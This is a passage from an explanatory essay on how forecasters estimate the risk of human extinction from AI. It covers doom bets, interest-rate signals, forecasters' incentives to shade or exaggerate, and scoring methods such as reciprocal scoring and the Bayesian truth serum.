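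These objections apply equally to lists of things that must go right. Someone who treats connected safeguards as independent, or forgets that humanity could survive without one of them, will underestimate the chance of survival. Forecasters can check for such errors by estimating the same risk both ways. If a forecaster gets a 5% risk of extinction from the steps to extinction and a 60% risk from the steps to survival, at least one of her lists is flawed.

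### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low total raises a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discussed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were interested in calculations such as those physicists made to show that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. Such a calculation gives the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound. A person deciding what to believe should also allow for the chance that it isn't. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

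$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the argument, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Checking the reasoning, or finding a second argument that doesn't share its assumptions, would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the original calculation, which would hardly change the answer.

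A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of many doubtful steps might put the risk of extinction at one in a billion. Sceptics in the 2023 project distrusted long theoretical arguments for danger, but an estimate this small also depends on a theoretical argument, that every step on the list is necessary. If a sceptic allowed a 1% chance that the list was badly wrong, and thought the risk would be 0.1% in that case, their overall estimate could not be lower than one in 100,000.

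High estimates need the same correction, but it usually changes them by a smaller factor. If an argument implies an 80% risk and has a 10% chance of being worthless, the estimate falls to about 72%. If the argument has a 50% chance of being worthless, the estimate is still at least 40%. Whether the estimate is high or low, the forecaster needs a probability to use if the argument fails, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula cannot provide one. Blake would probably base his on the slow pace of past change, and Teshi on what happened to the large mammals.

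## What do forecasters gain or lose by the number they give?

A forecaster has a lot of freedom in choosing a starting point for the risk of extinction, and she may choose the one that suits her. On ordinary subjects, money discourages this, because a trader who exaggerates the chance of a recession will lose money to people who judge it better. The usual bet doesn't work for extinction, because someone who bet on it and won couldn't collect. Econlib, an economics website, once discussed a list of bets and called one of them, that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, the silliest because winning it would mean nothing.

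The opposite ticket, which pays $100 in 2050 if humanity is still alive, should have the same price as a safe government bond that pays $100 in 2050, whatever buyers think about extinction. The two pay the same amount in every future where anyone can spend it. A buyer who sees a 20% risk of extinction before then should pay a fifth less for the ticket than someone who sees none, but she should also pay a fifth less for the bond, because it is equally useless if everyone is dead.

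Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give a general version of this point. Let $M$ be the value today of an extra dollar in some possible future, which is zero if nobody is alive to spend it. An asset that pays $Y$ at a certain date then has the price $V(Y) = E[MY]$, the average of $MY$ over all possible futures. For two assets that pay $Y$ and $Y'$ on the same date,

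$$\frac{V(Y)}{V(Y')}=\frac{E[MY]}{E[MY']}=\frac{E[MY\mid M>0]}{E[MY'\mid M>0]}$$

The chance that $M$ is above zero multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. Comparing two payments on the same future date therefore can't show how likely investors think extinction is, though comparing money now with money later might.

### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan has made bets of this kind. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives. Suppose the pessimist receives $100 now, could otherwise borrow at 4% a year, and puts the chance of extinction within five years at $p$. She breaks even if she promises to repay

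$$R = \frac{100 \times 1.04^{5}}{1-p}$$

$R$ is about $152 with a 20% risk and about $123 with a 1% risk. If the borrower believes the risk is 20%, the lender believes it is 1%, and both could get 4% elsewhere, any repayment between $123 and $152 looks like a good deal to both.

The method is much less useful for small risks, because the break-even repayments for risks of 0.1% and 0.01% differ by only 11 cents. It also works badly over long periods. On a $100 loan due in 2100, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction from AI implies a repayment of about $1,829, and the AI experts' 3% implies about $1,878. Changing the interest rate by 0.04 percentage points would make as much difference.

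The best-known prepaid bet began in 2017, and Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Caplan paid $100 to Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date, or if someone has deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world.

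Yudkowsky could have had reason to take the bet even if he thought doom by 2030 was less than 50% likely. He receives $100 and may have to repay $200, which would break even at 50% if there were no interest to consider. But Caplan could have earned interest on his $100 over those 13 years, and Yudkowsky might have had to pay interest to borrow it elsewhere. The table shows the risk at which the bet breaks even for someone who could otherwise borrow or lend at a given rate after inflation.

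| Yearly interest rate after inflation | Break-even risk of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

Caplan describes the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. The bet also doesn't show whether the lender's estimate is 1% or one in a billion, because a lender with either estimate would accept the terms.

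Impatience also makes it harder to infer a forecast from such a bet. A student with credit card debt at 20% would gladly take $100 now and repay $152 in five years, which works out at under 9% a year, for reasons unrelated to AI. So would someone who expected AI to make everyone so rich that $152 would hardly matter. Yudkowsky's stated reason was different from both. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky wanted the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets. That was presumably half a joke, but with $100 at stake, neither man had much reason to care about the exact odds.

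The lender also has to trust the borrower. If he sees a 1% risk of extinction and a 10% risk that the borrower will vanish or go broke, he needs about $137 back in five years rather than $123. An observer who forgot about default would think the lender saw an 11% risk of extinction.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which the pessimist, Greg Colbourn, received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. The bet runs for less than four years, so Colbourn needed a much higher probability of doom than Yudkowsky did to come out ahead. If he could have borrowed at 2% after inflation, the break-even risk was at least 46%. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks pessimists would do if they took their own view seriously.

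This is a fair challenge to people who expect the end within a few years, but it has little force against most of those who worry about AI. Someone who puts extinction at 25% by 2100, and spreads the risk evenly over the years, faces a yearly risk of about 0.4% by her own estimate. On financial grounds alone, that justifies paying an interest rate only 0.4 percentage points higher than she otherwise would. Even someone who puts extinction at 50% by 2030 has a 50% chance of still owing enormous debts that year if she borrows heavily, and banks usually limit how much she can borrow by requiring proof of income. She may also prefer to spend her time and money trying to prevent the disaster.

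### Interest rates as a forecast of doom

Prepaid bets are rare and tiny, but the bond market allows millions of people to exchange money now for money later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect AI to transform or end the world. People who think they may not be alive to spend their savings will save less, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect to be much richer in future will also save less, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. A simplified version of the standard rule for interest rates after inflation is

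$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

Here $\rho$ is people's ordinary impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A 20% chance of extinction over 30 years would add about 0.7 percentage points to the rate. Growth of 30% a year, Chow and colleagues' threshold for beneficial transformative AI, would add far more. A high rate wouldn't show whether investors expected extinction or rapid growth, but a low one would seem to count against both. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, in January 2023, real interest rates at maturities of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong about it.

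Their evidence mostly concerns growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, and data from 89 countries gave similar results. For extinction, they rely on theory and on research about how people save when they expect to die sooner. But the risk of extinction may affect saving differently from the risk of one's own death. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who care about their children can partly offset their own deaths by leaving descendants, which extinction makes impossible. But extinction can also seem so distant and speculative that people ignore it.

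Even if the theory is right, the bond market is too imprecise to settle most of the dispute. The XPT's AI experts put the yearly risk of extinction from AI at about 0.04%, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.005%. If every investor switched from one estimate to the other, interest rates should move by less than 0.04 percentage points.

It is also unclear who would correct the market if it were wrong. A trader who thinks others are underestimating the danger can bet that interest rates will rise, but she profits only if other investors adopt her view while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise the sensible response is to save less, and one person's spending won't move the bond market. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that funds pay analysts to find good investments, but nobody pays them to find out whether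 the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to stop investing.

Other economists question whether AI would push interest rates in the expected direction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world where the households that are richest when transformative AI is invented will control the most AI labour. Households compete for wealth beforehand, which raises rates substantially even though no one fears extinction. In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate instead falls almost to zero, even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

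Andrews and Farboodi looked at how US government bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Investors seem to react to AI progress, but Chow and colleagues' theory suggests that rates would have risen if the releases had made people expect faster growth or fear extinction more.

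Taken literally, the simplest model implies that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes here include extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. The second reading is hard to believe, because if 30 such changes had lasted and added up, investors must have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, or about 90% by 2100. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. For example, AI may enrich wealthy people who save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They say they can't determine from their data which explanation is right, so we can't yet use bond yields to estimate how many investors fear extinction.

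### Why forecasters shade or exaggerate

With so little money at stake, other rewards probably matter more. A forecast can win its author respect, attention, a job or a grant. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that, in forecasts of ordinary events, such rewards can push forecasters either toward the consensus or away from it.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, but one forecaster's own research points to 6%. If her research is about as reliable as the common view, her honest forecast is 4%, halfway between them. But suppose she also wants clients to think her research is good, and they will judge it by how close it came to actual growth. If they trust her to be honest, they can work out from a forecast of 4% that her research pointed to 6%. She expects growth of 4%, so she wants them to think her research pointed to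 4%. An honest forecaster whose research pointed to 4% would forecast 3%, so she forecasts 3% too.

Her incentive reverses if she enters a contest in which the closest forecast wins. Her rivals' forecasts will cluster near 2%, so if growth is close to 2%, she would have to share the prize with many of them. She gains by moving away from the crowd. In general, if $\tau$ is the precision of her research and $\nu$ the precision of the common view, the weights she gives her research are

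$$w_{\text{honest}}=\frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu},\qquad w_{\text{reputation}}=\left(\frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}\right)^{2},\qquad w_{\text{contest}}=\frac{\sqrt{\tau^{2}+4\tau\nu}-\tau}{2\nu}$$

| What she wants | Weight on her own research | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 4% |
| A good reputation among clients who trust her | 0.25 | 3% |
| To win a contest with many entrants | 0.62 | 4.5% |

Clients may eventually notice that forecasters shade their numbers towards the common view. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that forecasters who care about their reputation then can't communicate everything they know, even if they want to. Their forecasts no longer lean that way, but they become vaguer, perhaps little more than "high" or "low".

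Reputation can also encourage exaggeration. A forecaster who knows she is talented may want to prove it by departing further from the common view, because talented people have more reason to depart from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that financial forecasters tend to stray too far from the common view, as the contest model predicts, and that older forecasters stray further. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen later combined reputation, competition and bias in a single model in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2011).

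Probabilities are open to the same distortions. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should usually report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than she believes, even under a proper scoring rule. If both think an event has a 10% chance and the rival reports 10%, she can report 9% and score better if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 90% likely.

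These theories only partly apply to extinction. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that everyone eventually sees the outcome and that forecasters don't care what people do with their forecasts. Neither assumption holds for extinction. They also mention two earlier models in which the audience judges forecasters without seeing the outcome. One predicts that forecasters will be cautious, and the other predicts that they will exaggerate.

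An audience that can't check a forecast against an outcome can still judge it by how reasonable it sounds, which depends on what the audience already believes. Two people might both privately put the risk at 2%, but one works among people who mostly say 20% and the other among people who mostly say 0.1%. If each moves her public estimate halfway towards her colleagues' on a logarithmic scale, the first will say 6.3% and the second 0.45%. Their public estimates would differ by a factor of 14, although their private estimates are the same. Nobody has measured how much of the real disagreement arises this way.

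### Who benefits from a high or low estimate

Safety researchers have a reason to favour high numbers, because a large risk makes their work important and helps them raise money. titotal suggests that some may be motivated to believe they are saving humanity rather than "merely working on technical software problems". But researchers who want a university post or a hearing from ministers may worry about sounding like cranks, which gives them a reason to state a lower number than they believe.

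AI companies also have mixed motives. A warning that AI could end the world implies that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors, but it may also frighten customers and invite regulation. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that talk of existential risk serves mainly as an "ideological distraction" from the power that technology companies already have, and that a speculative bubble has inflated this talk. Companies might well benefit from such a distraction, but that doesn't show that anyone raised an estimate to create one, and it can't explain why people with no stake in the companies are worried too.

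A low number can be just as convenient. Someone who owns shares in AI companies or enjoys working for one would rather not believe that AI will kill everyone. titotal mentions the ostrich effect, in which people avoid information that would distress them, and normalcy bias, the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present. Sceptics can also win an audience by mocking people who predict catastrophe, and an academic who dismisses a strange new danger risks less embarrassment than one who takes it seriously and turns out to be wrong.

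Superforecasters have a reputation to protect, and they earned it on questions where dramatic events usually didn't happen. People may call a superforecaster an alarmist if she puts the chance of extinction at 20% and humanity survives, but no one could criticize her for saying 0.1% if humanity died out. Everyone else faces the same imbalance, so it can't explain why some people give high estimates. Those people must either believe their numbers or have some other reward that outweighs the risk of looking foolish.

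Forecasters may also choose a number for its effect on other people. An adviser who believes the risk is 2%, and considers that unacceptably high, may be tempted to say 10% if she knows that ministers ignore anything below 5%. Another adviser may believe the risk is 10% but say 1% because he fears that a panic would lead to bad laws. Listeners who suspect this will start to adjust the numbers they hear. If they assume that every campaigner doubles her estimate, they will take an honest campaigner's 10% to mean 5%, which gives her a reason to start doubling too.

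The XPT probably reduced some of these pressures, since many participants used anonymous usernames and had no obvious audience outside their teams. But it also added a new pressure by paying participants to persuade each other. The two groups' estimates for AI still differed by a factor of eight, so public pressure probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, although people may keep their professional habits even when they write anonymously.

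### Who takes part

Incentives can shape a group's estimate even if every member is honest, because they can influence who joins. The clearest evidence of selection in the XPT is that 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts' median might have been lower with fewer such people, but we can't tell from these percentages alone how much lower, or whether the movement made people worried or attracted people who already were.

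Rosenberg and colleagues selected participants more deliberately in their 2023 study of AI risk. They found the concerned participants through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. This was a reasonable way to find the thoughtful people with high estimates that the study needed. But the size of the gap between the two groups partly reflects the choice of participants, so it is not evidence of how common either view is among AI specialists.

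Personality might also matter. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the XPT was a much stranger commitment for experts than for superforecasters, who already saw themselves as tournament forecasters. The experts who stayed to the end may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader also guessed that worried participants would score higher on neuroticism, because a general sense of danger would raise their estimates for every risk. That would fit the finding that people who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high.

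Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question than the concerned participants, were more likely to meet deadlines and answered emails well, so they may have been more conscientious. But nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who are used to tournaments with deadlines, and the concerned participants may have had busier jobs. Some early reviewers of the study also suspected that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences.

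This is all conjecture, because neither project gave its participants a personality test. The reader who proposed the idea suggested giving one, and also recruiting a third group of academics who don't work on existential risk but whose time is about as valuable as the experts'. If the academics who agreed to take part also gave high estimates, the decision to join such a tournament might explain part of the gap, while low estimates would make the experts' field or knowledge look more important.

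### Why a motive doesn't refute an estimate

An expert's motive for giving an estimate can be a reason to give it less weight, though people often treat it as evidence that the estimate is wrong. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and asks an expert whether it does. If the expert is impartial and has a 90% chance of answering correctly whether or not the claim is true, a "yes" should raise the listener's credence from 10% to 50%. If the expert's salary depends on saying "yes", and he would say it whether or not the claim is true, his answer should leave the listener's credence at 10% rather than lower it.

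Most experts presumably fall somewhere between these two. If an expert would say "yes" 95% of the time when the claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false, his "yes" should still raise her credence to about 17%. A sceptic's "no" shouldn't change anyone's credence if he would say it whatever the evidence.

Motives matter less when an expert gives reasons that other people can check. A safety researcher may have looked for examples of AI systems deceiving their users because such examples help her raise money. If other laboratories can reproduce them, her motive doesn't make them less real. A listener should worry more about what she left out, and can ask someone with the opposite motive to look for it.

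A forecaster's motives matter most when they give only a number. Researchers could measure the effect of those motives more directly than they have. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest comparing anonymous forecasts with signed ones. A survey on extinction could recruit safety researchers, company employees and superforecasters, and tell half of each group, chosen at random, that their estimates would appear under their names. If signing raised the estimates in one group and lowered them in another, that would be good evidence that people adjust their numbers to suit an audience. If signing made no difference, motives could still be affecting the estimates, since people who benefit from a belief often come to hold it sincerely.

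## Can forecasters be rewarded for honesty when no outcome will be seen?

Bets cannot reward an honest forecast of extinction, because nobody could collect. But other people's forecasts are available within days, and a tournament can pay people for predicting those. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described a similar game in which a newspaper prints photographs of faces and gives a prize to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win should pick the faces she expects others to pick, even if she prefers different ones. To learn about extinction from such a game, organisers have to design it so that a forecaster does best by predicting that others will give the probability she herself believes.

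### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records and splitting them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose the five members of one team put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%, so their median is 0.5%. Each member of the other team wins $100 minus $10 times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between their answer and that median. An answer of 3% earns $37.50 and an answer of 1% earns $97.50. An answer of one in a million also earns $97.50, even though it is 5,000 times lower than the median, so a tournament on extinction would do better to measure errors as ratios.

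Honesty can be rewarded because each forecaster knows that the people on the other team are skilled and have the same incentive. If she expects them to research the question carefully, her best guess at their answer is whatever careful research suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they must match each other without talking.

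People can also agree on a bad answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters who predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium if all three give it, since nobody can gain by changing her answer alone.

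To rule out the two lazy equilibria, they assume that one of the three always does the modelling, that the others know this, and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. Under these assumptions, a lazy answer can't win. This doesn't hold for the scoring rule they recommend for real tournaments. If 11 members of a 12-person team write 0 and one diligent member writes 500 million, the median is still 0, and the other team does best by writing 0 too. Under that rule, forecasters have a reason to work hard only if they believe that most of the other team is doing so.

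The proposed rules are therefore meant to make laziness and cheating difficult. Organisers can require regular contributions to team discussions and have judges rate the explanations. Two friends on opposite teams could agree in advance to give the same number, so organisers should keep membership anonymous, or use several teams and score each person against a randomly chosen member of another team.

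A forecaster may also ignore good evidence that she thinks the other team hasn't seen, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each person on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 12 has a 28% chance of missing it, while a team of 50 has a 0.5% chance.

### The pull of a published estimate

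A forecaster might also lean too heavily on figures that everyone has read. In the formal model that Karger, Monrad and colleagues use, she cares about being right, with weight $\alpha$, and about matching the others, with weight $\pi$. If $\theta$ is the right answer and $\bar f$ is the average of the other forecasts, her best report is

$$f=\frac{\alpha\,E[\theta]+\pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha+\pi}$$

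They show that she will simply report what her own research suggests. The proof assumes, however, that the forecasters start with no shared view of the answer. If they do share one, and an honest forecaster would give her own research a weight of $w$, then in equilibrium she gives it only

$$\frac{\alpha w}{\alpha+\pi(1-w)}$$

Suppose everyone has read that the risk of extinction is 5%, and one forecaster's own research points to 1%. If both figures are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 3%. If the prize matters to her nine times as much as accuracy, she gives her research a weight of one eleventh and reports 4.6%. A larger prize may make people work harder, but it also makes them more reluctant to move away from the published figure. Discussion within a team helps only if she expects the other team to discover the same things.

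Reciprocal scoring also works badly when a team can guess the other's leanings and copy them instead of studying the question, as Karger and colleagues warn in their 2022 report on existential risk. This is a serious problem for forecasts about AI, because the two sides' views are well known. Someone paid to predict the median of the concerned group in the 2023 study could write 20% without thinking about AI. Organisers would need teams whose views are hard to guess, which probably means putting people from both sides on each team.

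### Tests on questions with answers

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month. The subjects included COVID-19 cases, oil and share prices, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They recruited members of the public through Prolific and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by predicting the outcomes, and another by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the same prizes, so their accuracy did not affect their chances of winning. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions, with prizes for predicting the outcomes.

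The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. The last column covers forecasters' range of estimates, from the value they gave a 5% chance of being too high to the value they gave a 5% chance of being too low.

| Group | People | Error of central estimates | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
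| Paid for predicting superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for predicting outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against reality for central estimates, and both beat the control group. Across the whole range, reciprocal scoring achieved only about two-thirds as much improvement as scoring against reality, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). This is a little worrying for forecasts of extinction, because extinction is an extreme outcome.

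The people asked to predict the superforecasters' answers may also have just given their own views. Their median forecast for new COVID-19 deaths in India on 30 June was 2,464, close to the 2,406 from the group predicting outcomes, while the superforecasters' median was 1,565. If so, they did what the designers want forecasters to do, but the experiment provides little information about people who try hard to guess other people's opinions. The superforecasters were also competing to match real outcomes, a check that neither group would ever face on extinction.

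A second study came closer to those conditions. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a ban on large gatherings. Nobody can observe what an unadopted policy would have done, so the forecasters earned bonuses for matching the other team's median. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported their forecast that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do little, but gave weaker support to their favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

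The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and those predictions show how reciprocal scoring can reward a shared mistake. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By 29 September 2021, the United States had reported almost 317,000 deaths that year. A forecaster who had predicted this in August 2020 would have earned a smaller bonus than one who predicted 110,000.

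In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something different, by about 15% on average. Some did so because they thought the other team might be biased, and some because they thought they knew things the other team didn't. These distortions are modest, but the question was about an epidemic that everyone could follow in the news, and the participants had no well-known camps to imitate.

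### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring makes it costly to hold an unusual opinion and report it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, describes a way to reward honest answers even from people who believe they are in the minority. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how many others will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

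$$\text{score for an answer}=\ln\frac{\text{actual share of respondents who chose it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average here is a geometric mean, and respondents earn a separate reward for accurate predictions.

To see why honesty is rewarded, suppose a survey asks whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. Everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 40% or 10% of people believe it is. A respondent who believes it is takes her own opinion as evidence that the opinion is common. She now thinks there is an 80% chance that the share is 40%, so she expects 34% of people to say "yes". A respondent who doesn't believe it is expects 22%.

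If the true share is 40%, the average prediction will be about 26%, and "yes" will score 0.42. If the true share is 10%, "yes" will score −0.83. The worried respondent expects "yes" to score 0.17 on average and "no" to score −0.12, so she should say "yes", even though she is sure most people will say "no".

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes an experiment in which people reported which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist. Claims to recognise the invented items scored badly, and people whose pay depended on their scores made fewer such claims.

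The method assumes that many people respond, that they start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion is, and that those who share an opinion draw the same conclusions from holding it. People who argue about extinction may not share those starting beliefs, since Karger and colleagues found that the XPT participants most concerned about AI overestimated how worried others were.

Even if the conditions hold, Prelec's method is for finding out what people sincerely believe, whether or not they are right. Sceptics who put the risk at 0.12% and worried researchers who put it at 20% could all be honest. The method would be most useful against pressure on forecasters to shade their numbers to suit an audience. If estimates stayed as far apart when forecasters were rewarded for honesty, we could be more confident that the disagreement was sincere.

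### Self-resolving markets

A market would have the further advantage of letting people learn from each other. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose one in which forecasters report a probability one after another. After each report, the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The organisers then pay nearly everyone according to how well they predicted the final report. If a forecaster said $p$ and the final report is $q$, her score is

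$$q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is the logarithmic score with the last forecaster's probability in place of the outcome. Her expected score is highest when $p$ equals her expected value of $q$. Suppose she believes the risk is 2%, and thinks later evidence has a one-in-three chance of raising the final report to 5% and will otherwise lower it to 0.5%. The weighted average of these is 2%, so she should report what she believes.

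The last forecaster's report can substitute for the truth because she has seen more than the earlier forecasters, but only if she learns from their reports and combines them sensibly with what she knows. In the persuasion experiments, however, months of argument hardly moved either side. If traders in such a market were equally stubborn, the final report would depend mostly on who happened to be last.

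If the last forecaster is equally likely to be a sceptic who says 0.12% or a worried participant who says 20%, everyone paid according to the final report should say about 10%, whatever they believe. An observer might mistake this for a consensus, although nobody in the market would think the risk was 10%.

### Are people who predict others well more likely to be right?

Skill at predicting other people's forecasts, called intersubjective accuracy, might also help identify whose estimates to trust. Participants in the XPT predicted each other's forecasts as well as making their own. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that those who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. In July 2023 the institute added that the pattern held among both superforecasters and experts.

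The low estimates may be more likely to be right. A person who predicts others well has presumably listened to their arguments and knows that her own view isn't universal, and both should help her forecast. In the 2021 experiment, people who tried to predict superforecasters also made fairly accurate forecasts of real events, which is some evidence for the connection.

But the pattern could arise regardless of skill. People often start from their own opinion when guessing what others think, which works well if their opinion is typical. Of the XPT's 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, most of whom gave low estimates. A superforecaster who assumed that everyone agreed with her would have been roughly right about most participants. An expert who put the risk at 20% would have had to understand people who disagreed with her to be as accurate.

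The pattern among experts doesn't remove this problem. Experts with low estimates were closer to the superforecasters, and probably to the typical expert as well, since a few very high estimates lie far above the experts' median. Measuring errors in percentage points would also favour people with low estimates, because a guess can be far too low and still miss by only a few points.

Results on questions with known answers don't settle the matter, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and estimates of long-run risk. If people who are good at predicting others were much better forecasters in general, the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates.

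A weak effect could have gone undetected, though. Suppose intersubjective accuracy correlates at 0.3 with real accuracy and at −0.3 with estimates of risk. If real accuracy and estimates of risk are not otherwise connected, the correlation between them would be only −0.09. That is too small for a study of 169 people to detect reliably, and too small to justify much more trust in low estimates.

Researchers could separate skill from having typical opinions by testing people on subjects unrelated to extinction. If those who best predicted other people's forecasts of hydrogen prices or election results also gave low estimates of extinction, typical opinions about extinction alone would not explain the link. Researchers would still have to check that these people were better at predicting events, because a group can understand its own members well and still be wrong about the world.

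### How LEAP's 23% became a probability

Even specialists can mistake a prediction of opinion for a prediction of fact. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average LEAP expert gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the experts had been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario over the slow and moderate ones at the end of 2030.

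Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the mistake, and titotal explained why it mattered. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability of $p$. She expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share $b$ to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

$$s=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

If she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% to choose it when it isn't, an answer of 23% means she gives rapid progress only a 4% chance. If she expects a more cautious panel, with 60% choosing "rapid" when it is and 5% when it isn't, the same answer means she gives it a 33% chance. The survey did not ask for these two percentages, $a$ and $b$, so readers can't recover her belief from her answer.

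Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. The 23% may therefore mix some panelists' own probabilities of rapid progress with other panelists' predictions of the vote. This affects any calculation that uses the answers as probabilities, including an average of LEAP's catastrophe forecasts weighted by 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

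The institute corrected the report but defended the question. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, but the panel's vote will be a definite number, so the institute can score everyone's predictions. Karger added that even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can give useful information about what colleagues will say.

Both are good reasons to ask about the panel's vote, but the answer is still no substitute for the panelist's own belief. titotal suggested that each panelist give her own probability of rapid progress, which nobody can score objectively, and then predict what the panel would say if progress turned out to be rapid. Researchers could check the prediction in 2030, and readers who wanted to know what she believed could look at the probability.

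## Do the numbers carry any information?

A panelist who gives her own probability of rapid AI progress at least shows readers what she believes, but some critics think nobody else should give weight to such a number when the subject is extinction. A probability could be informative by being close to the truth, by faithfully reporting what someone believes, or by helping someone decide what to do. It can be informative in one of these ways without the others. For example, an honest fortune-teller who predicts a plane crash reports her belief accurately, but her prediction doesn't give a passenger a good reason to cancel a flight.

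### The case that the numbers are guesses

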